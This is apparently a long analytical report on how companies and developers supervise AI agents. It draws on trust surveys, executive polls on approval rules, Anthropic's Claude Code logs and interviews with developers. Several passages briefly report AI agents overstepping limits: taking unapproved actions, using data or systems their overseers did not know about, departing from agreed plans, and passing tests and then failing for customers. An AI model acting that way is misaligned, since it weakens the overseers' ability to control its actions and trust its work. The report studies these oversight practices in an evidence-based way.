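Experienced developers, who are probably the best reviewers, are the most sceptical. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that in JetBrains' 2026 survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Beginners may be right, since AI is more likely to outperform them, but they are also less able to notice when it does not.

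In the developer surveys, trust did not consistently rise with use. Between 2024 and 2025, more developers used AI but fewer trusted it. A year later, they were willing to delegate far more, although their general opinion of AI had barely changed. The tools improved greatly in that time, which probably did more than familiarity to change what developers would delegate.

### How use can grow while trust falls

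At any one time, people who trust AI more also tend to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Yet in the countries they surveyed twice, average trust fell as use at work increased. Both can be true because trust can fall for everyone while the more trusting people still use AI more than others do.

Much use of AI requires little trust. A developer who can run a test in ten seconds loses almost nothing by trying the AI's code, even if it is often wrong. Under the expected-cost rule, this use needs little trust because review is quick and errors caught in review do little harm. As people find more such tasks, AI use can spread even if no one becomes more willing to rely on AI when they cannot check its work.

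New users can also lower the share of users who trust AI without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI and 30 of them, or 50%, trust it. If 20 reluctant colleagues then start using it and only four of them trust it, the share falls to 34 of 80, or about 43%. This may explain part of the fall in trust among developers if the trust question mainly reached people who use AI. It cannot explain the fall among the public, because the Melbourne team asked both users and non-users about trust.

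Gillespie and colleagues think that people became more cautious because they saw AI make mistakes. If so, trust fell partly because people who had expected too much now have a more accurate view. This would resemble the forecasting experiments, in which participants lowered their estimates of a model after seeing its results. But the surveys measured only how much people trusted AI, not how reliable it was at the tasks they used it for, so they cannot show whether trust became better calibrated.

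The study's country figures also fit this explanation poorly. If using AI at work had lowered trust, trust should have fallen most where use grew most. In Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, the share of employees using AI rose by 23 to 29 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, but their average trust in AI at work changed by only −0.2 to +0.1 on the seven-point scale. In Japan, use rose by only two percentage points and trust fell by 0.6. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between growth in use and change in trust is about 0.75, so trust tended to hold up better where use grew more. Seventeen countries are a small sample, and in some, such as China and India, nearly everyone surveyed already used AI at work in 2022, so use had little room to grow. Still, the pattern suggests that news coverage and public debate may have lowered trust as much as personal experience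 did, or that employees who lost trust were slower to start using AI.

Some employees rely on AI, whether or not they trust it, because they feel they have little choice. Almost half of those in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they did not use it, and about two in five sometimes or often felt unable to finish their work without it.

Pressure may also lead cautious employees to check AI output less carefully. Among employees who used AI, 42% said they at least sometimes relied on its output without evaluating it, and another 24% said they rarely did so. More than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work, and those who felt more strain were more likely to use it carelessly. An employee who doubts the AI but needs it to finish on time may approve its output as quickly as one who trusts it completely.

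## What companies say they require and allow

Company rules determine whether anyone has to approve an AI system's output, and surveys of executives seem to conflict on what those rules are. Some suggest that hardly any company lets AI act alone. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, reported that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian news report, describes a survey by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) in which 10% of organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement. According to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*, people still verify about 70% of agents' decisions.

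Other surveys suggest that companies have already given up much of this control. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. In a survey for the consultancy Avanade, covered in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, more than half of managers said their teams' AI could act without routine review. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI do things that needed human approval a year earlier. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), nearly every leader would let agents change the live systems that customers and staff depend on, under some conditions.

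Two surveys repeat their questions often enough to show changes over time. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) is one round of a quarterly survey of large American companies. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes the August round of a monthly survey by the technology news site VentureBeat.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Who ran or sponsored it | What the figure counts | Result |
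|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, via Lichtenberg | July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | Workato (automation software) and Amazon Web Services | Fully trust agents to run core processes | 6% |
| Dynatrace, via ITPro | January 2026 | 919 senior leaders | Dynatrace (monitoring software) | Agents' decisions that people verify | About 70% |
| TCS, via Sostav | 2026 | Over 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | TCS (IT services) | Let agents decide in several functions without a person's agreement | 10% |
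| KPMG | April to May 2026 | 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | KPMG (audit and consulting) | Over the next 6 to 12 months, a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision" | 52% |
| EY and Oxford Economics | July to August 2026 | 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries, all at organisations that use agents | EY (audit and consulting) | Let agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
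| VentureBeat, via Plumb | August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | VentureBeat (news) | Among those with agents: let automated tests alone approve some production changes, or plan to within a year | 56% |
| Caylent | Published August 2026 | 200 senior leaders in the US and Canada | Caylent (cloud services) | Would let agents change production systems under some conditions | 98% |
| Avanade, via Help Net Security | August to September 2026 | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Avanade (technology consulting) | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes with no human approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |
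| Illumio, via Help Net Security | Published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Illumio (security software) | Let AI take actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |

### How one company could give all these answers

Suppose the online shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200 without prior review, while an employee approves larger refunds and checks a sample of the smaller ones each week. A year ago, an employee approved every refund. The manager probably wouldn't claim to trust the agent fully, so the shop would fall outside the 6%. It would also fall outside the 10% in the TCS survey because its agent works in only one business function. Yet the manager could truthfully tell Avanade that the AI acts within defined rules without routine review, Illumio that it does things that used to need approval, and KPMG that a person validates its outputs.

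Most surveys in which companies look cautious ask whether AI may act alone as a general rule, while most in which they look permissive ask whether it ever does. A company where people review only exceptions can answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

The same applies to Genpact and HFS Research's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations*, which surveyed 545 senior executives. Nearly 80% of organisations ran agents under supervision, with people keeping final approval over "most actions". Agents could still take other actions without approval, so many of these companies could also be among EY's 41%.

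### What "fully trust" measures

The 6% chose the most extreme answer. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% only with supervised uses or non-core processes. In total, 88% trusted agents with at least some work. Most (72%) thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The top answer meant trusting agents fully with the company's most important processes. Few finance directors would trust even their own accountants that much, and many companies require a second signature on large payments. If an agent was good but fallible, a leader with well-calibrated trust in it would choose one of the middle answers.

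In other surveys that offer "fully trust" as an answer, few respondents also choose it, and many use the technology anyway. Jenkins-Smalley's *Insight to Impact* reports that 96% of companies in Avanade's 2025 survey used AI to guide decisions, but only 26% fully trusted its output. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), one in twenty organisations fully trusted automated tests of their agents, but two-thirds let those tests alone approve some changes or were building systems to do so.

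The 6% figure is also old. In July 2025 only 9% of the organisations surveyed had fully deployed agents, and half were still piloting or exploring them, so most of the leaders were judging a technology they had hardly used. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the figure is not a reliable guide to opinion in late 2026.

The TCS figure is more recent, but it also sets a demanding condition, that the agent makes decisions in several functions, such as sales and finance, without a person's agreement. Only 9% of respondents said their companies used agents that could safely coordinate work between different business applications, so few companies had agents they could allow to do this. Others have cited the 10% as the share of leaders who are confident letting AI handle complex tasks unwatched. That would measure trust, whereas Sostav reports the figure as a measure of permission.

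Questions about specific tasks are more informative. EY asked whether leaders trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval. In the 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% did, compared with 33% in the rest. That works out to about 34% overall, against about 25% for regulatory filings. Only 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. More leaders apparently trusted agents with payments than let agents make them, perhaps because their payment systems or auditors did not yet allow it.

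Executives who distrust AI agents may still approve their decisions without careful review. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a survey of senior data executives in which only 11% thought agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance. Yet 72% would approve an agent's critical decision even if they could not review the reasons for it. Their approval would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each decision, even if they could not explain why the decision was right.

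### What KPMG's respondents agreed to

The best-known evidence that companies are demanding more human review comes from KPMG's announcement *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), which reported that 63% of organisations "now require human validation of AI agent outputs", up from 22% a year earlier. The announcement overstates how strict the requirement was.

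KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), the slides for the same quarter, describes the answer as a "human-in-the-loop" approach in which a person validates outputs but does not oversee each of the agent's actions or decisions. Companies that chose it therefore accepted that some actions would go unreviewed. At the shop, an employee could validate outputs by approving each proposed refund or by reading a list of refunds the agent had already paid. Only approval before payment would protect the shop from a payment it could not reverse.

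KPMG (2025) asked leaders which measures their organisation was putting in place to reduce the risks of agents in the next 6 to 12 months, and the 2026 slides refer to the same period. Leaders may therefore have been describing rules already in force or rules their company had yet to write.

Respondents could choose several measures. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), which covers the third quarter of that year, the four published answers add up to 240%. One answer was stricter than output validation, and 61% chose it, saying they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human-in-the-loop oversight. That share was 28% at the start of the year and 45% in the second quarter, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2* (2025). The slides for 2026 do not show this answer. If KPMG stopped offering it, some leaders who would have chosen it may have picked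 output validation instead, which would explain part of the later increase in output validation.

KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 nearly half of organisations had human-in-the-loop controls "across high-risk workflows", which is yet another description. For the third quarter of 2026, KPMG's *Executive Insights* gives no figure for output validation but reports that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI is not allowed to make decisions on its own. A dash in the table means that these KPMG publications give no figure.

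| Quarter | A person validates outputs, but not each action | Not comfortable with autonomous agents; will require human oversight | Bar autonomous decisions in defined high-risk cases | Deploying agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 22% | 28% | – | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 25% | 45% | – | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 61% | – | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | – | – | – | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | 57% (slides) or 63% (press release) | – | 43% | 54% |
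| Q2 2026 | 52% | – | – | 53% |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | 49% | 62% |

KPMG did not explain why its slides and press release give different figures for the first quarter of 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported the share as "nearly 60%", which fits the figure in the slides better. The two figures may come from different groups of respondents. In the previous quarter, KPMG reported a sample of 130, but the answers in one of its tables add up to 305 people.

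Human validation may not have become less common in the spring of 2026. KPMG's figure fell to 52% from either 57% or 63%, and 57% is the better starting point because the slides for both quarters use the same wording. The samples were 237 and 204 leaders, so even if KPMG had drawn them at random, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine percentage points. The fall from 57% is well within that range, while a fall from 63% is slightly outside it.

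The rise since early 2025 is far too large to be chance, but it does not show that companies with agents became stricter, because many more companies had agents to supervise by 2026. In early 2025, only 11% were deploying agents, so most leaders were describing how they would supervise agents they did not yet have.

Leaders may also have changed what they count as an agent. Reported deployment fell from 42% to 26% in a single quarter, and KPMG suggested that leaders had adopted stricter definitions. If so, a company could stop reporting deployment without switching any agents off, and its answers about supervising agents could change for the same reason.

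The share of companies that say they bar AI from making autonomous decisions in high-risk cases rose from 43% to 49% in two quarters. If the samples were of similar size, chance could also explain this rise, and the survey's wording changed slightly between the two quarters. The other companies do not necessarily let AI decide high-risk cases. Some may have no agents involved in such decisions, and others may leave the choice to whoever sets up the agent.

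In the second quarter of 2026, 47% of leaders said they would override an AI output that conflicted with legal or regulatory requirements, and 43% would do so if a confidence or quality score fell below a set minimum. A third said overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. Leaders who rely on confidence scores have reason to check them first, since the scores often overstate a model's accuracy.

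### How much authority agents already have

EY provides the most detailed recent figures on what companies let agents do. Its respondents all worked at large organisations that use agents, so the results do not apply to companies in general. Of these organisations, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal tasks, such as searching for information or summarising documents, and 60% used them for tasks that involve customers. Far fewer let them initiate financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%).

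The 41% is the share of organisations that let agents make or approve material decisions, and it doesn't measure how many decisions agents make. A bank with 300 agents would count if just one could approve a supplier's invoice. The phrase "make or approve" also combines two roles, deciding and reviewing, since an agent that approves an employee's expense claim is acting as the reviewer.

Capable human judgment covered most or all agents at 62% of the organisations EY asked, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent. A company could be in the first group but not the second if it supervises nine of its ten agents, or supervises all ten but skips the checks in busy weeks.

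According to Avanade's figures, 54% of managers said standalone generative AI tools could either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19% had tools that finished whole processes without routine approval, so the other 35% must have had tools that acted within defined rules. Another 29% required explicit human approval before the AI acted. Full autonomy was thus less common than prior approval, although the 54% headline figure suggests the opposite.

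Illumio's survey shows a similar gap between small permissions and large ones. Although 70% of those surveyed had dropped at least one approval requirement in the past year, only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work. The 70% could include a company that now lets its AI reset passwords without approval but still requires approval for everything else.

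Some companies cannot check everything their AI produces. MIT Technology Review Insights surveyed 400 senior data and technology executives in July and August 2026 about agents that analyse business data. Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* reports that only 24% could evaluate all the insights their agents produced. Most decided case by case what to evaluate, based on risk or on whether they had the staff. 29% relied mainly on other AI agents to evaluate the insights, and 53% expected to do so in two years. A company can keep its rule that someone must check the output but in practice have software do it.

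### Incidents and near misses

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had an issue or near miss with an AI agent in the past year that required someone to step in or repair something. EY did not measure how serious these were, and the figure includes wrong actions that the organisation's controls blocked before they had any effect.

One would also expect a figure close to 100% from any large user of agents. If one action in 1,000 needs a person to step in, and these failures are independent, a company whose agents take 5,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one. The shop, with 2,000 refunds a week, would pass 5,000 within three weeks. The number of serious errors per thousand actions would be more useful, but none of these surveys gives it.

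Surveys with narrower definitions find fewer incidents. In September 2026, IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those changed their AI policy in response. In Illumio's survey, three in four organisations had an AI-related security issue or a warning sign of one, and about a quarter had an agent that took an unapproved action.

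EY also asked organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly whether they had stopped every such action before it took effect. Of those that could monitor, detect and recover across most or all of their agents, 77% said they had, compared with 62% of the others. Both shares are probably too high, because an organisation can only count the errors it notices. One that rarely checks its agents will miss more errors and may sincerely report a perfect record, so the real difference between the two groups could be larger than 15 points.

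### How far VentureBeat's results moved in three months

VentureBeat's survey shows how unstable results from small samples can be. In June 2026, 66% of respondents said their organisations let automated tests alone approve some production changes, or were building systems to allow this within 12 months. The share was 75% in July and 56% in August.

Part of this change may come from how VentureBeat calculated the shares. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, which reproduces the June results, gives the 66% as a share of respondents. The August figure leaves out the 16% whose organisations did not use autonomous agents. Among all 140 August respondents, the share was 47%.

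The fall from July to August is harder to attribute to chance. The 56% is a share of about 118 people, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of plus or minus nine points. Plumb also reports a statistically significant rise, from 20% to 42%, in the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. The August survey included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

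However, these calculations assume random samples, and VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part. A different group answered each month, so one month might have attracted more banks, or more people whose agents had recently failed. Margins of error don't account for such differences. It is unlikely that so many companies changed their policies in four weeks.

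The figure also combines practice with plans. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already allowed production changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still working towards this. The 32% is a better guide to practice, because the total would fall if a company abandoned its plan, even if its agents did nothing differently.

Tests before launch can miss failures, which gives companies a good reason to keep human approval. Among organisations that test agents before launch, 61% had released at least one AI agent or feature in the past year that passed its tests and then failed in front of customers.

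### What executives know about their own companies

Executives who answer a survey on behalf of thousands of employees are often estimating. Avanade's respondents at least described their own teams, but their answers hardly varied between very different kinds of AI. The share reporting AI that acts without routine review was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for standalone generative tools, and 56% for each of the other three types. One of those three, robotic process automation, follows fixed rules and is usually installed to run unattended, whereas many generative tools only produce a draft for the user. Such similar figures suggest that many managers gave a general impression rather than describing each system.

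Engineers who build AI agents report controls less often than leaders do. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 165 builders and 95 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Leaders were more likely to report automated rollbacks or off switches for agents (62% against 52% of builders), reviews after incidents (69% against 62%) and defined service standards (62% against 54%). In groups this small, chance could explain any one of these gaps, though all three are in the same direction. The leaders and builders also may not have worked at the same companies.

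Among senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene. That authority is of little use when nobody notices what an agent is doing, and half of the senior leaders had already discovered an agent using data or systems they did not know about.

Leaders can also be less confident when the question is more precise. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Anyone with a monitoring screen could easily say yes to the first question, but answering the second means thinking about what the screen leaves out.

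The same caution applies to Dynatrace's finding that people verify seven in ten agent decisions. To measure that share, a company would have to record every decision and every check, and decide whether a click on "approve" counts as verification. The leaders surveyed probably gave estimates. Records of what people approve and reject do not depend on an executive's memory, but few companies publish them.

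### How sponsors influence the results

Most of these surveys come from companies that could gain business from the results. Illumio, Monte Carlo and Dynatrace sell tools for controlling or monitoring software, and EY, KPMG and IBM sell advice on managing AI. All six benefit when companies believe that AI use has grown faster than their ability to control it. Caylent, Genpact and TCS sell services that help companies automate, so they benefit when executives believe that their competitors are already automating. This doesn't mean the numbers are false, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline.

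Caylent's 98% depends almost entirely on the question. It counts every leader who would let agents change production systems under some conditions, however strict. Caylent's own chief technology officer still described humans in the loop, saying that speed comes from letting them approve agents' work quickly. In VentureBeat's survey the same month, 42% of organisations with agents expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Many of those respondents could also have answered yes to Caylent's question.

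Sellers of governance advice often compare companies' future plans with their current controls. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders from August and September 2025, 74% of companies planned to use agents within two years, while 21% had mature governance for autonomous agents. A company that will introduce agents in 2027 did not need mature controls for them in 2025, so these figures don't establish that oversight lags behind use, although Mint's *Must shift AI from adoption to transformation* presents them that way. IBM's survey similarly compares the 75% who expected agents to have some decision-making power by 2027 with the 37% whose governance was designed to grow with them. A fairer test would ask only companies that already use agents, as EY did.

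EY's headline finding is that organisations with all three of its control capabilities were more likely to name savings of time or cost among agents' most valuable results (64% against 39%). EY states that this is a correlation. Well-run companies may be better both at controlling agents and at saving money with them, in which case buying better controls would not produce the savings.

### Findings that survive

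Findings are most reliable when sponsors with opposing interests agree on them. Genpact, which sells automation, and KPMG, which sells advice on risk, both found that companies generally keep people involved in agents' work. Avanade and Illumio, which sell different products, both found that many companies let AI take some actions that nobody reviews individually. Exception review is consistent with both findings and is probably common among large companies that use agents, though few of the surveys asked about it by name.

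There is also good evidence that companies keep more control where more is at stake. This pattern appears in EY's low figures for contracts and payments, in the limits to low-risk uses that VentureBeat's respondents described, and in the older Harvard Business Review survey. It is consistent with the expected-cost rule and partly fits what Salesforce's customers asked for in 2023.

Companies have probably also given AI more authority over the past year. Illumio's 70% figure relies on people's memory of what needed approval a year earlier, but reported use of agents grew in KPMG's survey over the same period, and a company with more agents has more actions to authorise. The size of the change is uncertain because none of these surveys repeated the same question with the same companies.

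The exact percentages are much weaker evidence. The 6% and 10% do not measure how many companies let AI act alone, and the 99% does not measure how often agents do harm. KPMG's 63% does not mean that a person approves each action, and VentureBeat's summer results do not establish a trend. A supplier that quotes any of these figures to show what "most companies" do should be able to say which actions the survey covered and whether a person had to approve them before they took effect.

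## How people supervise AI in recorded use

Some AI suppliers have published figures from their own logs. The logs can show whether a user approved an action, let the agent run or stopped it partway, but not whether the user read anything before clicking "approve".

### Nearly a million actions

The broadest such record is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It draws on two sources. The first is Anthropic's public API, which lets outside companies connect their software to Claude and build agents on it. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the company can follow whole sessions.

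Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the API records, so they had Claude classify each action using the instructions and conversation before it. Claude judged how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. By Claude's classifications, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

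The 73% counts any kind of human involvement. Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, because a record can contain the words of someone who isn't steering the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates may also miss some involvement, because a customer's employees may check the agent's work later in software that Anthropic cannot see. The 73% is close to the share of agents' decisions that Dynatrace's respondents said people verify, but this doesn't confirm either figure, since a person can take part in a task without verifying the result.

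The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample, while roughly 270,000 actions had no apparent human involvement. These two figures alone don't show how many of the irreversible actions people approved, which could be anything from none to all. The 0.8% is also an average, and the share may be much higher in a particular use. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where developers can usually undo an edit, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. If the online shop's agent took three actions per claim (looking up the order, examining the photograph and paying), a third of its actions would move money.

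Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent worked. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for independence, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. This fits the survey evidence that companies keep more control where more is at stake. The scores are rough, though. Agents trading cryptocurrency on their own scored only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

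### Less involvement in complex tasks

People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). This looks like the opposite of what the expected-cost rule recommends, since agents are more likely to make mistakes on hard tasks.

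Anthropic suggests two reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The time needed for review supports the first reason. If a task takes 200 actions and each approval takes 15 seconds, approving them all takes 50 minutes, while carefully checking the finished work might take ten.

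Counting by action may also make long tasks look less supervised than they are. A developer who agrees on a plan with the agent and then tests the result might be involved in only a few of the 200 actions, but has still checked the work.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

In Claude Code's records, experienced users supervise the program differently from new users. When Anthropic collected the records, the program asked users by default to approve each action. The company has since replaced that default with an automated check on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

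Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned approvals off can step in only by stopping the agent partway. Experienced users interrupted more, so some of them have probably moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent, with a human on the loop instead of in it. If they had just stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less, or at least no more.

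The evidence that they watch closely is weaker than the evidence that they approve less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the same figures to mean that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and they did leave about 91% of turns alone. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by cause:

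| Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To change what they were asking for | 5% |

If the top row also applies to experienced users, they stopped about 3% of turns to correct the agent or give it missing information. A user can tell that an agent is stuck by how long it is taking.

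The experienced users were also unusually active. The data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been bolder from the start, and the models and the product had improved by the time they reached 750 sessions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a typical user's habits change with experience. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

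Long unsupervised runs were rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in customers giving its agents more work. More importantly, the case for or against such rules depends on how many harmful actions each style of supervision stopped, and these records show only how users supervised the agent.

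### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and obtain missing passwords or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

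These stops are a form of exception review in which the AI picks the exceptions. They are useful for long tasks because no one has to watch the agent. For example, the shop's agent could ask an employee which of two orders a photograph belongs to and work on other claims while it waits.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. A buyer would also want to know how often the work was wrong when the agent did not ask. Counting questions cannot show this, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not stop to ask.

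### Supervision before and after the work

Interviews with developers cast doubt on how much live monitoring takes place. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result, though they rarely watched it work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only skimmed it.

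This partly fits the Claude Code records. The developers split large jobs into small ones that agents finished quickly, and there is little to watch in a 45-second turn. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, which would fit with users interrupting slow or stuck agents. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A log would record that as an interruption even if the developer had been doing something else until then. Seventeen people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Anthropic's much larger dataset doesn't record what users were looking at.

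The developers put more effort into supervision before and after the agent worked than during the work itself. Beforehand, some listed actions the agent must never take, such as deleting files, and many broke tasks into parts they could test separately. Afterwards, they read the changes and ran tests, with a thoroughness that depended on the stakes. One developer working on serious software within a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Both roughly followed the expected-cost rule, though neither did the calculation.

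Developers also had difficulty reviewing agents' code. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and each time an agent fixed a problem, they had to check everything again because it might have changed something else. Some coped by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and some by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Neither shortcut is safe, since an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the errors that a person or the agent wrote them to catch.

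Newer usage data also suggests that people exercise much of their control through instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about 10 actions overall. The figure was 5 in sessions where the user seemed a novice at the task and 12 where the user seemed an expert.

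Knowledgeable users thus let the agent do more between instructions, apparently without harming the results. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, 15% of novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. However, Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well might have made the user look more expert. Anthropic also left out automated runs with no user involved, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably receive the least supervision.

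### Agents that companies build

Outside programming, the best evidence comes from the people who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, most often in technology, finance and corporate services.

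In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams deliberately limited their agents, accepting a less capable system so that they could control it. Errors accumulate over long tasks, so a person who intervenes after ten steps has a chance to correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Several teams also released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and people were on hand to notice them. Even when an agent served outside customers, it typically assisted an expert, who made the final check. People often did not supervise agents in real time. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches for people to use later.

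For about 74% of deployed systems, human evaluation was also the main evidence of whether the agents worked. The 75% of teams that used no formal benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with agreed scoring) compared versions on real users or asked experts for feedback, partly because few existing benchmarks fitted their work. If a company that relies on human evaluation removes its reviewers to save money, it also loses its main way to check whether the change was safe.

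Pan and colleagues recruited participants through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks. Every survey question was optional, so several results are based on fewer than 70 answers. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams were using models from mid-2025, and stronger models have probably lengthened the typical run since then. The reasons for stopping an agent at intervals should stay valid longer than the ten-step figure.

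### Salesforce's support agent

Salesforce's customers at Dreamforce in 2023 wanted people closely involved in nearly every use of AI. A year later the company put an AI agent on its own help site to answer customers without an employee approving each reply. It first opened the agent to 200 users in a four-week pilot. The public launch came on 11 October 2024, according to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*. Fisher (2026) reported in *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* that by May 2026 the agent had handled 4 million enquiries, twice as many as the human staff.

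The company has published several figures for the share of conversations the agent resolves, including two on a single page from Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary.

| Published | Conversations handled | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 500,000 | More than 84% |
| Around July 2025 | 1 million | "More than 85%" and "nearly 80%" |
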